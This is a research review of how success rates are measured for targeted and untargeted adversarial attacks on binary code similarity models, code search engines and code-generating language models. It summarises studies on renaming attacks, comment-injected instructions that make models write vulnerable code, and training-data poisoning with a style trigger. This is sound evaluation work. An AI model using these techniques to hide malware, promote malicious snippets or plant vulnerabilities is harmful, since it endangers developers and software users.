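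The attack chooses edits without using K or the other functions in the pool, so the differences between the rows below come from the test, not from the quality of the search. All the rates are weighted rates for the top ten. The starting rates are averages of the study's four pre-attack rates, and the chance rates depend only on K and the pool size.

| Pool size | Targeted: chance | Targeted: before | Targeted: after | Untargeted: chance | Untargeted: before | Untargeted: after |
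|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 31.3% | 30.3% | 83.4% | 68.8% | 4.5% | 83.2% |
| 128 | 7.8% | 7.1% | 57.1% | 92.2% | 13.9% | 95.8% |
| 512 | 2.0% | 1.5% | 33.8% | 98.0% | 25.7% | 98.3% |
| 1,000 (seven models) | 1.0% | 0.8% | 28.9% | 99.0% | 27.9% | 98.8% |

Targeted and untargeted attacks succeed at almost the same rate with 32 functions, but untargeted attacks succeed more than three times as often with 1,000. A paper could report either result for the same attack on the same models, depending on the number of functions.

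The last row leaves out ZEEK, a model that compares hashed fragments of each function. The study reports that, with a pool of 1,000, ZEEK never ranked any of a function's variants in the top ten, including the unaltered function itself. The untargeted success rate against ZEEK is therefore 100% even without an attack. This is probably a test error, because ZEEK found about half the variants with a pool of 512 and ranked 77% of the variants in the top 100 with the pool of 1,000. Including ZEEK barely changes the untargeted average, which becomes 99.0%, but lowers the targeted average to 25.3%.

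K also affects whether a targeted success implies an untargeted one. *Attacking the First-Principle* calls targeted mimicry the strongest form of evasion because a targeted success "trivially" causes an untargeted error. In a ranking, that is guaranteed only if K is small. If K is 4 and the four target variants fill the top four places, none of the source's own variants can appear there. If K is 10, all four target variants and all four source variants can appear, so a targeted success doesn't guarantee an untargeted one.

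### Successes that come before the attack

The starting rate is the share of cases that meet the success condition before any editing. For untargeted success at 1, it rises from about 35% with a pool of 128 to 55.19% with a pool of 512. With the larger pool, more than half the cases would therefore count as successful attacks even if the attacker changed nothing.

High starting rates can make a weak attack look strong. When Chen and colleagues ran the older attack from the 2024 study on GMN, at least one target was in the top five for 70% of queries. But the figure was 67% before the attack, so the attack added only three percentage points. With a larger pool of 512, the starting rates on their four models were only 8% to 23%.

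A success rate can even be lower than the starting rate, measured before the attack. Capozzi, Tang and colleagues also attacked Catalog1, which compares fingerprints of short byte sequences and doesn't use machine learning. At least one variant was outside the top ten in 64.79% of cases before the untargeted attack and in 53.52% after it, so by that measure the attack helped the analyst. But the attack did hide some functions completely, since the share of cases with all four variants outside the top ten rose from 0% to 19.72%.

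Researchers can largely avoid this problem by attacking only cases the model handles correctly, as in the code2vec tests, or by comparing a function only with itself.

### Chance and random edits

If 128 functions are ranked at random, each variant has a 10/128 (7.8%) chance of landing in the top ten and a 92.2% chance of landing outside it. The weighted rate is the average share of variants that land where the attack aims to put them, so its chance rates are also 7.8% for attacks that aim for the top ten and 92.2% for attacks that aim outside it.

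A random ranking would put at least one of four variants in the top ten 28.1% of the time, and all four outside it 71.9% of the time. Before the targeted attack, at least one of the four target variants was in the top ten in only 15.62% of cases, well below chance, because variants of the same function tend to rank close together. For the same reason, all four started in the top ten in 1.44% of cases, compared with 0.002% by chance.

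The other useful baseline is random editing. The 2024 study applied as many rounds of random edits as the real attack used, and the targeted rate stayed at 7.53%, almost the same as both the chance rate and the starting rate. The choice among these baselines therefore hardly matters for a targeted attack.

The choice of baseline matters a great deal for an untargeted attack. With a pool of 128, the starting rate was 14%, random edits reached 50.22%, and a random ranking would score 92.2%. An attack with a 60% success rate would be far above the first baseline, slightly above the second and far below the third.

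The starting rate shows how often the model fails without an attacker, and random edits show how much an attacker gains by changing code at random. The chance rate shows what would happen if the model lost all ability to recognise the function. A random edit that scores 50% therefore leaves much of that ability intact, because the model still puts half the variants in the top ten, compared with 8% by chance.

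The full attack's 95.8% is above the chance rate, so the models ranked a function's own variants in the top ten less often than random ranking would. With pools of 512 and 1,000, the attack's rate is within half a percentage point of chance. At those sizes, the untargeted rate can hardly rise further, and it no longer shows whether the model can't recognise a function or ranks it as especially dissimilar.

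The average for random edits also hides large differences between models. Untargeted rates ranged from 17.87% for BinFinder, which uses features meant to withstand code obfuscation, to 79.92% for ZEEK. Targeted rates ranged only from 6.09% to 9.89%.

Very large pools make the untargeted chance rate almost meaningless as a target. Jia, Tang and colleagues tested FuncFooler on pools of 11,120 and 16,650 functions, where a random ranking would push the original out of the top five more than 99.9% of the time. The 2.43% to 8.34% of originals that the models still found after the attack are about 80 to 185 times as many as chance would give. The attack hid most functions from an analyst who reads five results, but the models could still recognise something in them. (The paper's printed formula for accuracy after the attack counts the originals that were *not* found. Its text and results make sense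 only if the figure counts those that were.)

### Comparing like with like

A high untargeted rate shows that the search no longer finds the function, but not that the attacker can control what the model finds instead, because random edits and even a random ranking can also produce high rates. A targeted rate well above its starting rate is much better evidence of control, since random edits and random rankings don't often put a chosen function in a small top-K. But a low targeted rate doesn't show that a model is safe, because the altered function may still have disappeared from the results for its own variants.

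Whether the two rates can be compared depends on the question. An analyst who searches 128 functions and reads ten results may want to know which attack is more likely to work. The analyst can compare the raw rates to find out, as long as both attacks use similar source functions and the same editing limits, and the success conditions match what the attackers need.

The raw success rates don't show which goal is harder in general. With a pool of 32, both attacks ended at about 83%, but the untargeted attack had raised its rate by 79 percentage points and the targeted attack by 53, so the untargeted attack did better when judged by improvement.

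When the chance rates are matched, the answer changes and the targeted attack does better. With a pool of 128 and K set to 100, an untargeted attack succeeds when it pushes a variant into the last 28 places. A random ranking would put 21.9% of variants there, and the attack achieved 49.8%. The equivalent targeted test, with the same chance rate, is to bring variants into the first 28 places. The targeted attack brought 57.1% into the first ten, so at least that share reached the first 28.

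The calculation shows that the usual gap between the two goals depends heavily on using a small top-K, even though analysts don't care whether a function is in the last 28 places and the two attacks start from different positions. A function's own variants usually start near the top and have to fall past almost everything, while a random target starts anywhere in the ranking.

A paper that compares targeted and untargeted attacks should report K, the pool size, how many variants count, and the starting rate for each goal. It also needs a random baseline with the same edit limits, because random edits achieve far less under a tight limit such as FuncFooler's. If the paper uses score thresholds, it should give each model's scores for similar and dissimilar pairs so readers can see how strict each threshold is.

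Publishing the rank of every variant before and after the attack would be better still. Readers could then calculate both success rates for any K, and estimate them for other pool sizes, without rerunning the attack.

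## Which attack succeeds more often, and does it carry over to other models?

Untargeted attacks on models that compare compiled functions usually succeed more often than targeted ones, and they carry over to other models much better. But the gap varies widely between models, and two studies that used the same targeted attack got conflicting results on how well it carries over.

### Three models attacked both ways

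In 2023, Capozzi, D'Elia and colleagues ran targeted and untargeted attacks on Gemini, GMN and SAFE. The table shows the best success rates, with the targeted attack tested on random pairs. It also shows the average number of instructions that successful Spatial Greedy attacks added, with a limit of 60.

| Model | Targeted: success | Untargeted: success | Targeted: instructions added | Untargeted: instructions added |
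|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 31.60% | 53.89% | 44 | 11 |
| GMN | 59.68% | 93.81% | 28 | 4 |
| SAFE | 60.68% | 90.62% | 25 | 8 |

The best rates come from more than one attack. The targeted rate for Gemini comes from the white-box attack, and the untargeted rate for GMN comes from a grey-box version of the greedy search. Using Spatial Greedy throughout would change each rate by at most about four percentage points.

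The result was similar for the 63 functions from the Mirai malware. The untargeted attack stopped models from matching a modified function to its original in nearly 78% of cases, while the targeted attack made them match it to a chosen harmless function in a little over half. Successful black-box attacks added about 43 instructions when targeted and 5 when untargeted. The sample is small, but it suggests that the gap also exists outside the open-source projects in the main test.

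### Does a targeted attack need more edits?

These counts exaggerate the extra editing that a targeted attack needs. According to the journal version of the study, the targeted search kept adding instructions until the score reached 0.96, although 0.8 already counted as a success. The untargeted search stopped at 0.5, its actual success threshold. Some of the 25 to 44 instructions therefore only raised scores that were already high enough. (The journal version reports 40 to 52 instructions for the targeted attack, with the same success rates and the same untargeted counts.)

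The comparison is fairer when both attacks have the same small limit. With at most 15 new instructions, the targeted attack succeeded on 16% of pairs for Gemini, 31% for GMN and 37% for SAFE, more than half its success rates with 60 instructions. With the same limit, the untargeted attack succeeded on 23%, 66% and 56%. It still succeeded more often on every model, but by only 7 percentage points on Gemini.

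With the white-box attack, the difference in editing disappears or reverses. At the attack's largest setting, successful attempts on SAFE added about 39 instructions, whether targeted or untargeted. On GMN, they added 461 when targeted and 860 when untargeted. The 2024 study by Capozzi, Tang and colleagues also found more editing in untargeted attacks, which added about 246 instructions per success, compared with 143 for targeted ones. That study's search never stops early, so its counts don't show how few edits would have been enough.

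The length penalty in the 2024 study is a better test of how well targeted and untargeted attacks can do with little editing. For a 100-instruction function, each added instruction carries a penalty equal to 0.0001 points of similarity when the penalty's weight, λ, is 0.01, and 0.003 points when λ is 0.3. The table shows average results for Gemini, SAFE and jTrans with a pool of 128. The instruction counts cover only attacks that succeeded for all four versions of a function.

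| λ | Targeted: success | Targeted: instructions added | Untargeted: success | Untargeted: instructions added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.77% | 145 | 95.76% | 206 |
| 0.01 | 27.74% | 19 | 77.39% | 32 |
| 0.3 | 9.94% | 6 | 24.59% | 20 |

Before any attack, the rates on these models were 7.6% for the targeted condition and 18.3% for the untargeted one. With the small penalty, the untargeted attack kept about three quarters of its improvement over the starting rate, while the targeted attack kept less than half. With the large penalty, the attacks improved on the starting rates by only 2 and 6 points. An untargeted attacker can therefore manage with far less new code, but still needs some freedom to edit.

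### Eight models in order of robustness

The 2024 study's main test covers eight models, including two that are new here. Trex, a network similar to a language model, is first trained on records of running code. PalmTree is a language model that turns single instructions into vectors, which a second network combines. With a pool of 128, targeted attacks succeeded 57.06% of the time on average, and untargeted attacks 95.81%. Chen and colleagues give the study's rates as 45.4% and 97.04%, but those averages also include the results for a pool of 512.

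The next table lists the models from hardest to easiest to fool with a targeted attack. All rates are weighted rates for the top ten.

| Model | Targeted, pool of 128 | Untargeted, pool of 128 | Untargeted, pool of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZEEK | 26.07% | 95.23% | 66.75% |
| jTrans | 45.25% | 96.00% | 69.15% |
| Gemini | 48.25% | 92.99% | 85.07% |
| Trex | 54.85% | 96.17% | 86.38% |
| PalmTree | 63.60% | 96.69% | 88.78% |
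| GMN | 64.68% | 97.30% | 88.05% |
| SAFE | 64.80% | 98.30% | 93.15% |
| BinFinder | 88.95% | 93.80% | 88.28% |

With a pool of 128, BinFinder is the easiest model to fool with a targeted attack but the second hardest with an untargeted one. It is therefore a poor choice for resisting impersonation, though someone worried only about hidden functions might prefer it.

But the untargeted rates in that column barely distinguish the models, because they are all within about five points of each other and close to the rate a random ranking would give. A pool of 32 leaves more room for differences, and the untargeted order there is nearly the same as the targeted one, with ZEEK and jTrans the hardest to fool and SAFE among the easiest. BinFinder falls from second to sixth, nearly tied with GMN and PalmTree. Most of the apparent disagreement between the targeted and untargeted rankings therefore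 comes from a test that is too easy for the untargeted attacker.

BinFinder is unusual because imitation works almost as well on it as hiding. Capozzi, Tang and colleagues point out that it relies on features such as a function's constants and operations, which change heavily when code is added. An attacker can probably add code that reproduces many of the target's features without matching its control flow.

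Which model is hardest to fool can also depend on the method of attack. In the 2023 study's white-box tests, SAFE was the hardest of the three models to fool with a targeted attack and the easiest with an untargeted one. SAFE was never the hardest to fool in the black-box tests, so its apparent resistance to targeted attacks came from how hard it is to turn the attack's ideal vectors into real instructions.

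Good performance on ordinary searches doesn't predict robustness either. GMN, SAFE and Trex found 94% to 95% of a function's versions before the untargeted attack and 2% to 4% after it. Gemini fell from 71% to 7%, and ZEEK from 73% to 5%. The researchers see a trade-off between performance and robustness, but the differences after the attack are small, and BinFinder doesn't fit the pattern, since it fell from 91% to 6%.

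### Do the altered functions fool other models?

An attacker who can't query the defender's model can build an adversarial example on another model and hope that it transfers. Capozzi, Tang and colleagues tested this. For each of the eight models, they used the functions they had altered to fool it as queries on the other seven, with a pool of 128.

The untargeted examples succeeded on the other models 62.12% of the time, compared with 50.22% for random edits. The targeted examples succeeded about 9.5% of the time, compared with 7.53% for random edits. Both kinds of example beat random edits by 45 to 50 percentage points on the model they were built for. About a quarter of that advantage carried over to other models for untargeted examples, but only about 4% for targeted ones.

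The untargeted average hides large differences between models.

| Model tested | Random edits | Examples built for other models | Examples built for this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZEEK | 79.9% | 83.5% | 95.2% |
| GMN | 55.7% | 68.8% | 97.3% |
| PalmTree | 53.2% | 68.3% | 96.7% |
| Gemini | 67.8% | 67.7% | 93.0% |
| SAFE | 45.9% | 63.5% | 98.3% |
| Trex | 31.7% | 61.6% | 96.2% |
| jTrans | 49.7% | 60.8% | 96.0% |
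| BinFinder | 17.9% | 22.8% | 93.8% |

On Gemini, adversarial examples made against another model worked no better than random edits, so an attacker without access to Gemini would gain nothing by attacking another model first. On Trex, these transferred examples worked almost twice as well as random edits. BinFinder resisted both transferred examples and random edits, although the attack built for it succeeded nearly every time. ZEEK was the easiest model to fool with transferred untargeted examples and the hardest to fool with a direct targeted attack, so a robustness ranking also depends on whether the attacker can query the model.

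Examples built for PalmTree transferred best, with an average success rate of 73.35%, and they fooled Trex 88.33% of the time. The researchers attribute this to the kinds of edit used. Most of PalmTree's edits added code whose effects are undone, which changes something that nearly every model uses. But these examples also added the most code, about 524 instructions on average compared with 133 to 238 for the other seven models, which may account for some of their success. The same doubt applies to the comparison with random edits, which ran for as many rounds but may have added less code.

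Examples built for BinFinder came second, at 70.65%, but that average excludes BinFinder itself, the hardest model to transfer to. If we exclude BinFinder from the other averages as well, examples built for SAFE do slightly better, at about 71%.

Targeted attacks did not transfer well between any pair of models. The highest rate was 16.70%, for examples built for Trex and tested on SAFE, where random edits reached 8.57%. Some pairs did worse than random edits.

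### Why one study found far more targeted transfer

Chen and colleagues report much higher success rates for targeted attacks, from 27.75% to 96.00%, with the same pool size and top-ten cutoff. They tested jTrans, SAFE, Gemini and GMN with both their own explainer-guided attack and the one from the 2024 study.

The new attack by Chen and colleagues can't explain why their transfer rates differ from those in the 2024 study. It transferred better than the older attack in 8 of 12 combinations of models, but both averaged about 47%. The studies differ even on the older attack, whose examples built for jTrans succeeded on SAFE 12.3% of the time in the 2024 study and 59.25% of the time in the tests by Chen and colleagues.

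Shared features probably explain the highest transfer rate. GMN can work with many kinds of features, and Chen and colleagues gave it the same ones as Gemini, so an edit that changed a function's features for one model also changed them for the other. Examples built for Gemini fooled GMN in 96% of cases, and examples built for GMN fooled Gemini in 65.5%. In the 2024 study, the rate was 10.80% in both directions.

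Shared features don't explain the rest. Even between a sequence model (SAFE or jTrans) and a graph model (Gemini or GMN), the older attack's examples transferred 37% of the time on average, compared with about 10% for the same combinations in the 2024 study.

Part of that difference comes from the large, complex functions that Chen and colleagues chose, because many of the targets ranked high before any editing. The starting rate, meaning the share of targets already in the top five, averaged 14% to 24% over the four versions, depending on the model. The transfer test used the top ten, so its starting rates must have been at least that high. In the 2024 study, the starting rates for the top ten were only 7% to 8% on the same four models. Chen and colleagues don't give starting rates or a random baseline for their transfer test, so we can't tell how much of a 28% success rate came from the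 attack.

The faulty formula printed for the weighted rate may also have inflated the numbers. If it was used for the transfer table, the correct rates could be as little as 40% of the reported ones. The lowest would then be between 11% and 28%, and the highest between 38% and 96%. A correct rate of 96% would mean that 3.8 of the four target versions reached GMN's top ten on average, yet attacks built for GMN itself brought only about 1.1 into its top five. This gives some reason to suspect inflation, but the different cutoffs make the comparison inconclusive.

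The 2024 rates are a better guide to targeted transfer between unrelated models because they come from randomly chosen functions and include a random baseline. But the result for Gemini and GMN suggests that a targeted attacker could succeed much more often by finding a substitute model that extracts the same features as the defender's.

### Are untargeted attacks easier because many answers will do?

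The transfer results fit the usual explanation for the gap, which is that an untargeted attacker can accept many wrong results while a targeted attacker needs a specific one. Different models arrange the same functions differently, so an edit that moves a function towards a chosen target in one model may move it somewhere else in another. The targeted attack then fails, but the untargeted attack can still succeed if the function ends up far from its own versions.

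Many different wrong results counted as success against BinFinder, but random edits still pushed only 17.9% of a function's versions out of its top ten, up from about 9% before any editing. The guided attack pushed out 93.8%. An attacker had to know which edits would produce a wrong result, and examples built for other models, without that information, mostly failed.

The usual gap even reverses for Catalog1, the fingerprint method that uses no machine learning. The targeted attack's success rate rose from about 22% to 42.85%, while the untargeted attack's rose only from about 31% to 40.02%. The researchers suspect that their edits can't change Catalog1's fingerprints effectively.

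The way Catalog1 measures similarity suggests why. It breaks each function into groups of four consecutive bytes and estimates the *Jaccard similarity* of two functions, which is the number of distinct groups they share divided by the number that occur in either. Suppose the source and the target each have 400 distinct groups and share 40. Their similarity is 40/760, or about 0.05. If the attacker adds code containing 200 of the target's groups that the source lacks, and leaves the original groups intact, the altered function shares 240 of 760 groups with the target, and their similarity rises to 0.32. But the altered function still shares 400 of 600 groups with its original, a similarity of 0.67.

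Adding code brings in new features without removing old ones. In a pool of mostly unrelated functions, it could therefore bring the target into the top ten while the original stays at the top. The attacker would then succeed at the targeted attack, which sounds harder, but fail at the untargeted one.

Untargeted attacks therefore benefit from having many acceptable answers only if the available edits can move a function away from its original. For most of the learned models, even random edits can do this. The gap between targeted and untargeted attacks also depends on how precisely the attacker can steer, since it nearly closed when the white-box attack didn't have to produce real code.

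### What the newer tests add

The strongest evidence for the gap in success rates between targeted and untargeted attacks still comes from older models. The newest of the eight models in the 2024 study date from 2023. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Wei and Shu repeated that study's comparison, because each tested only one of the two types of attack.

Uhm and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of error on six models, including Gemini, SAFE and Trex, using a different method for each kind. To make matching functions look different, they used eight kinds of code transformation, mostly without feedback from the model. One set of transformations swaps registers, reorders instructions and replaces instructions with equivalents, adding little or no code. It cut recall from 0.953 to 0.271 on BinShot and from 0.782 to 0.509 on SAFE, but only from 0.905 to 0.831 on Trex.

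To make different functions look alike, the researchers used the model's score to choose each new instruction. This attack succeeded up to 100% of the time and added an average of 14.75 instructions, although they describe such false positives as the harder goal. The result shows that a targeted attack guided by the model's scores can do better than untargeted edits made without them. It doesn't show that imitation is easier than hiding, because 100% was the best result and they selected only ten functions for the test.

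To find out whether the gap persists on current models, researchers would need to run the same search for targeted and untargeted attacks, on the same functions and with the same editing limits. They would also need to include models that share features and models that don't, because existing results suggest that sharing features greatly affects targeted transfer.

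## What do the two goals mean for code search and for models that write text or code?

Programmers often search for code with an English query, such as "fastest way to load data". The attacker edits snippets in the collection instead of the query, hoping that people will find and copy them. *Vulnerable Code Search*, posted in August 2026, describes an attack that edits a snippet unrelated to a chosen query until it ranks among the top results for that query.

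### Making a snippet match a query

The attack only renames variables and functions. It uses the gradient of one small model, CodeT5+, to find names that bring the snippet's embedding closer to the query's, and it favours names that resemble words in the query.

The researchers built the attack on CodeT5+ and tested it on CosQA, a set of 500 English queries and 500 Python snippets, with one right answer per query. For each query, they altered 10% of the wrong snippets, or about 50. Before the attack, CodeT5+ ranked the right answer in the top five for 88% of queries, and afterwards for about 2%. The rate also fell for three other models (OASIS, Nomic-embed-code and the commercial Voyage-code-3), from more than 90% to less than 15%.

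This result differs from the one for models of compiled functions, where targeted attacks hardly transferred between unrelated models. The likely reason is that all these search models respond to names that resemble the query. When the researchers ignored the gradient and chose names only by their resemblance to the query's words, the average similarity score on Nomic-embed-code still rose by 0.35, compared with 0.39 for the full attack. When they used the gradient without favouring the query's words, the score rose by only 0.23. An attacker can therefore steer a snippet towards a query without knowing much about the model.

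The attack transferred less well to C++. On a second benchmark, CLARC, the share of queries with the right answer in the top five fell from 94% to 79% for Voyage-code-3 and from 94% to 69% for Nomic-embed-code.

Renaming usually preserves behaviour, and the attack follows two rules to ensure this. Every occurrence of a name gets the same new name, and different names get different new names. The researchers parsed each altered snippet to check its syntax, but they report no test that ran the code. Their rules also don't cover clashes with names the attack leaves alone. For example, if a variable is renamed `list`, a later call to Python's built-in `list` could fail. In the paper's main example, the attack renames the method `write_fits`, which would break any other code that calls it by its old name. This is a problem for a change to a working project but hardly matters for a snippet that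 people copy.

### Is the goal about the snippet or the search?

The attack on each snippet is targeted, because the altered snippet must match one chosen query. But the harm to the search is untargeted, because the search fails whenever the right answer drops out of the top results, whatever replaces it. A success rate can therefore describe single snippets or whole searches, and the two rates can differ widely.

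On Voyage-code-3, the attack lowered the share of queries with the right answer in the top five by 82 percentage points. Only the altered snippets' scores changed, so a right answer could drop out only if altered snippets overtook it. At least one altered snippet must therefore have reached the top five for at least 82% of queries. But each query had 50 altered snippets, and at most five of them could reach the top five, so the attack's success rate counted by snippet is at most 10%.

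The paper's stated goal is to get a snippet into the top results, but it reports neither figure. It does report how much the similarity scores rose and how far the right answers fell.

The number of altered snippets also limits the harm. If the attacker alters five, the right answer can fall by at most five places, so an answer ranked first could drop to sixth, outside the top five but still in the top ten. The table shows this effect on CosQA as the percentage-point drop in the share of queries with the right answer near the top.

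| Model | Top five, 5 snippets altered | Top ten, 5 snippets altered | Top five, about 50 altered | Top ten, about 50 altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ | 54.0 | 3.2 | 85.8 | 87.4 |
| OASIS | 21.8 | 3.8 | 83.4 | 79.0 |
| Nomic-embed-code | 36.0 | 2.8 | 85.0 | 81.8 |
| Voyage-code-3 | 19.4 | 1.2 | 82.0 | 72.6 |

In these tests, every query had its own altered collection. The researchers also ran a more realistic test in which 20 queries shared one collection, with one altered snippet aimed at each query. The right answer often lost first place, but the share of queries with the right answer in the top five stayed at 90% for OASIS and 95% for Nomic-embed-code. By that measure the attack failed completely, but an attacker who wanted to plant one malicious snippet near the top might still have succeeded every time.

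The researchers also asked two general-purpose language models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Pro, to pick the function that matched a description. Altering two of the wrong candidates lowered accuracy by 14 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model and programming language. This is an untargeted measure too, since accuracy doesn't show whether the models picked an altered function or another wrong one.

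Researchers who study attacks on code search therefore need to say whether the attack is meant to promote a particular snippet or to keep users from finding the right one. They could also test an untargeted attack on a single snippet, editing a correct answer until the model no longer matches it to its query.

### When is a summary wrong?

The same code can have many correct summaries, so in *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code*, Du, Wen and colleagues (2023) couldn't use the test they used for labels. Instead, they counted an attack as successful if the new summary had a BLEU score of 0.

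BLEU measures how many words and phrases a text shares with a reference text, which for code is usually a summary written by a programmer. Let p₁ be the share of the output's words that also occur in the reference, p₂ the share of its two-word sequences that do, and so on up to p₄. Then

BLEU-4 = B × (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^(1/4)

B is a penalty for outputs that are shorter than the reference. If the output has c words and the reference has r, B is e^(1 − r/c) when c is less than r, and 1 otherwise. Scores run from 0 to 1, though many papers multiply them by 100. If the two texts have no four-word sequence in common, p₄ is 0 and so is the score.

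In September 2026, Duan, Lin and colleagues used the same criterion in *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models*. Their attack adds code that has no effect, rewrites loops and conditions, reorders statements and renames variables. It is untargeted for both models that output a label and models that write summaries. It succeeds if a correct label becomes wrong or a summary's BLEU-4 score falls to 0, and the researchers only attacked summaries that started above 0.

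Averaged over three models, the attack succeeded 35.50% of the time on clone detection, 98.54% on vulnerability detection and 73.51% on summaries. These rates don't show which task is easiest to attack, because the vulnerability detectors were right only about 64% of the time before the attack, and success is easier to reach on some summaries than others. An attack can count as a success if the summary merely loses the last four-word sequence it shared with the reference. The summaries' average BLEU-4 was originally only about 19 or 20 out of 100, so many probably had little overlap to lose.

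Vulnerability detection has only two labels, so the targeted and untargeted goals coincide. The reported attacks succeeded 97% to 99% of the time, both at making vulnerable code look safe and at making safe code look vulnerable.

They could also run most of the programs from the vulnerability test, and more than 98% of the altered versions they ran behaved as before. For summaries, they checked the edits but did not run the code. If an edit changed a program's behaviour, a different summary might be correct.

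### One summary, two criteria

Suppose a function deletes a user's account and files. The reference summary is "permanently deletes the user account and all its files". Before the attack, the model writes "deletes the user account and all its files", for a BLEU-4 score of 0.88. A targeted attacker wants the summary to contain the word "archives", so that a reviewer thinks the function is harmless. An untargeted attacker wants to reduce the score to 0.

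| Summary after the attack | Accurate? | BLEU-4 | Untargeted success? | Targeted success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| archives the user account and all its files | No | 0.74 | No | Yes |
| removes an account together with everything stored in it | Yes | 0 | Yes | No |
| archives old log entries once a week | No | 0 | Yes | Yes |

In the first row, the reference contains 7 of the summary's 8 words, 6 of its 7 two-word sequences, 5 of its 6 three-word sequences and 4 of its 5 four-word sequences. The product of these shares is 0.5, and its fourth root is 0.84. Multiplying this by 0.88, the penalty for being one word short, gives a score of 0.74.

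A reviewer who trusts this summary may approve a function that destroys files, yet the attack fails under the BLEU criterion. The second summary is accurate, but the attack that produced it succeeds under the same criterion. The first row also shows that, as with similarity scores, an attack can succeed at a targeted goal without succeeding at the untargeted one.

Whether a summary counts as a success also depends on the version of BLEU. Some versions add 1 to the counts for longer sequences so that short texts don't score 0 so easily. Under these versions, the accurate summary in the second row scores about 0.12 because it shares the word "account" with the reference, so it no longer counts as a success. Du and colleagues describe a score of 0 as no match at all, which fits these versions. Duan and colleagues describe it as a loss of four-word overlap, which fits versions without the added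 1. They also acknowledge that their criterion may not capture changes in meaning.

*CodeAttack* (Jha and Reddy, 2022) instead measures how far the average score falls. This counts partial damage, but it can't show whether a few summaries became useless or many changed slightly.

### Choosing words for the output

The "archives" criterion follows an older study of models that summarize and translate ordinary text. Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018), in *Seq2Sick*, changed a few input words to make chosen keywords appear anywhere in the output. For the untargeted goal, they required the new output to differ from the old one at every word position, because they considered making any change at all trivial.

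On 1,000 news sentences, this stricter untargeted attack succeeded 86.0% of the time. The targeted attack succeeded 99.8% of the time with one keyword, 96.5% with two and 43.0% with three. It was therefore easier than the untargeted attack with one or two keywords, although Cheng and colleagues call it the harder one. A targeted attack on text gets harder as the attacker tries to dictate more of the output. Cheng and colleagues note that forcing a complete sentence is harder still, and that a model may be unable to produce some sentences.

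Their results include a real case like the first row of the table. The summary "yeltsin stays home after illness" became "yeltsin stays home after police arrest". The new summary contains both chosen keywords, "police" and "arrest", but its first four words are unchanged, so it would fail the untargeted test. The keyword test also doesn't require the output to make sense, so "north police arrest fourth winter of food shortages" passed too.

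### Broken code and insecure code

Generated code is easier to judge than a summary because researchers can run it. In *XOXO*, Štorek, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used tests to measure two goals on eight language models. They studied coding assistants that add other code from the same project to the user's request. An attacker who can edit that code renames things in it without changing what it does, and the assistant then writes worse code for the user.

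The first goal is untargeted, and an attack succeeds if the generated code fails at least one functional test. Attacks achieved this 83.67% of the time on average over two sets of programming problems. The second, narrower goal is code that works but is insecure, meaning that it passes every functional test but fails at least one security test. Attacks achieved this 52.26% of the time. The paper's abstract gives an overall average of 73.20%, which combines the two goals.

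No piece of code can count as a success for both goals, because the first requires it to fail at least one functional test and the second requires it to pass them all. An edit that breaks the program therefore doesn't help an attacker who wants insecure code.

Štorek and colleagues describe the second goal as injecting specific vulnerabilities, but the attacker doesn't choose the kind of flaw, because each benchmark task has security tests for a particular weakness. Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025), who built the benchmark and describe it in *CWEval*, wrote a secure solution and at least one insecure but working solution for every task. The output the attacker wants is therefore known to exist, which isn't guaranteed when an attacker demands a particular sentence.

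The vulnerability results are based on very few tasks. Judging by the reported percentages, the Python part of the benchmark has 25 tasks, and the researchers tested the attack on each model using only the tasks it had solved correctly and securely. The attack succeeded on six of 12 tasks for GPT-4.1 and four of 10 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One more success would raise the rate by about 8 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 10 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

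The gap between 84% and 52% also can't be attributed to the goal alone, because the two goals were tested on different programming problems. Where the search had access to a model's confidence in its output, it looked for names that lowered that confidence. This helps to disturb the output but doesn't steer it towards a security flaw, so a search aimed at the flaw might do better.

The untargeted attack barely needed guidance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave no confidence scores, so the researchers tried random names one at a time and still broke 92.00% of its correct solutions on one set of problems and 98.42% on the other. Randomly chosen variable names often worked against code2vec too.

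*Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* (2026) describes an earlier attack with almost the opposite success condition, under which the generated code has to pass at least one test.

### Measuring a chosen flaw

Some studies measure security and function separately. Jenko, Mündler and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Code Completion*, report how often the completed code is vulnerable and how well the model still writes working code under attack. These two rates don't show how often an attacker gets code that is both insecure and working. If 60% of outputs are insecure and 60% work, the share that are both could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. Peng and colleagues object to separate benchmarks for a similar reason, since a model can do well on both without being able to write code that is both secure and correct.

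They also warn against using automatic code scanners to decide whether code is secure. In their example, a scanner caught two insecure ways of checking a web address but missed two others that differed only slightly, and it wrongly flagged a secure one. Such errors could make an attack appear to succeed or fail.

Models sometimes write insecure code without any attack, so the starting rate matters here as well. *Hidden in the Comments* (2026) reports rates with and without an attack for ten code models, with 700 outputs per model in each condition. On ordinary coding tasks, 1.7% to 5.1% of the outputs were vulnerable. When the input contained an instruction to write insecure code, the share rose to between 77.4% and 92.3%. Hiding the instruction in a comment doesn't change how the program runs, but the instruction explicitly asks for insecure code. The results therefore provide little evidence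 on whether harmless-looking changes, such as new variable names, can have the same effect.

The goal is more specific in *Poison with Style* (2026), where the attacker chooses one class of flaw in advance. The attacker poisons the model during training so that a certain coding style in the request triggers the flaw. For improper input validation, the poisoned model wrote vulnerable code 90.9% of the time with the trigger and 5.8% without it, compared with 3.4% for the original model. Researchers could measure attacks that only edit the input in the same way, by choosing the flaw beforehand and reporting how often it appears with and without the edit.

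## Which goal matters in practice, and do defences cover both?

Whether an attacker needs a targeted attack depends on how the defender uses matches. An untargeted attack is enough if the defender flags code that matches a known bad function, because the attacker only has to prevent that match. If the defender clears code that matches a trusted function, the attacker has to create a match, which takes a targeted attack.

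| What the analyst does | What the attacker wants | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Searches firmware for known vulnerable functions | A vulnerable function stops matching its known versions | Untargeted |
| Searches a product for copied code | The copy stops matching the original | Untargeted |
| Skips functions that match a trusted library | A malicious function matches a library function | Targeted |
| Investigates every match with a known vulnerability | Harmless functions match vulnerable ones and waste the analyst's time | Targeted |
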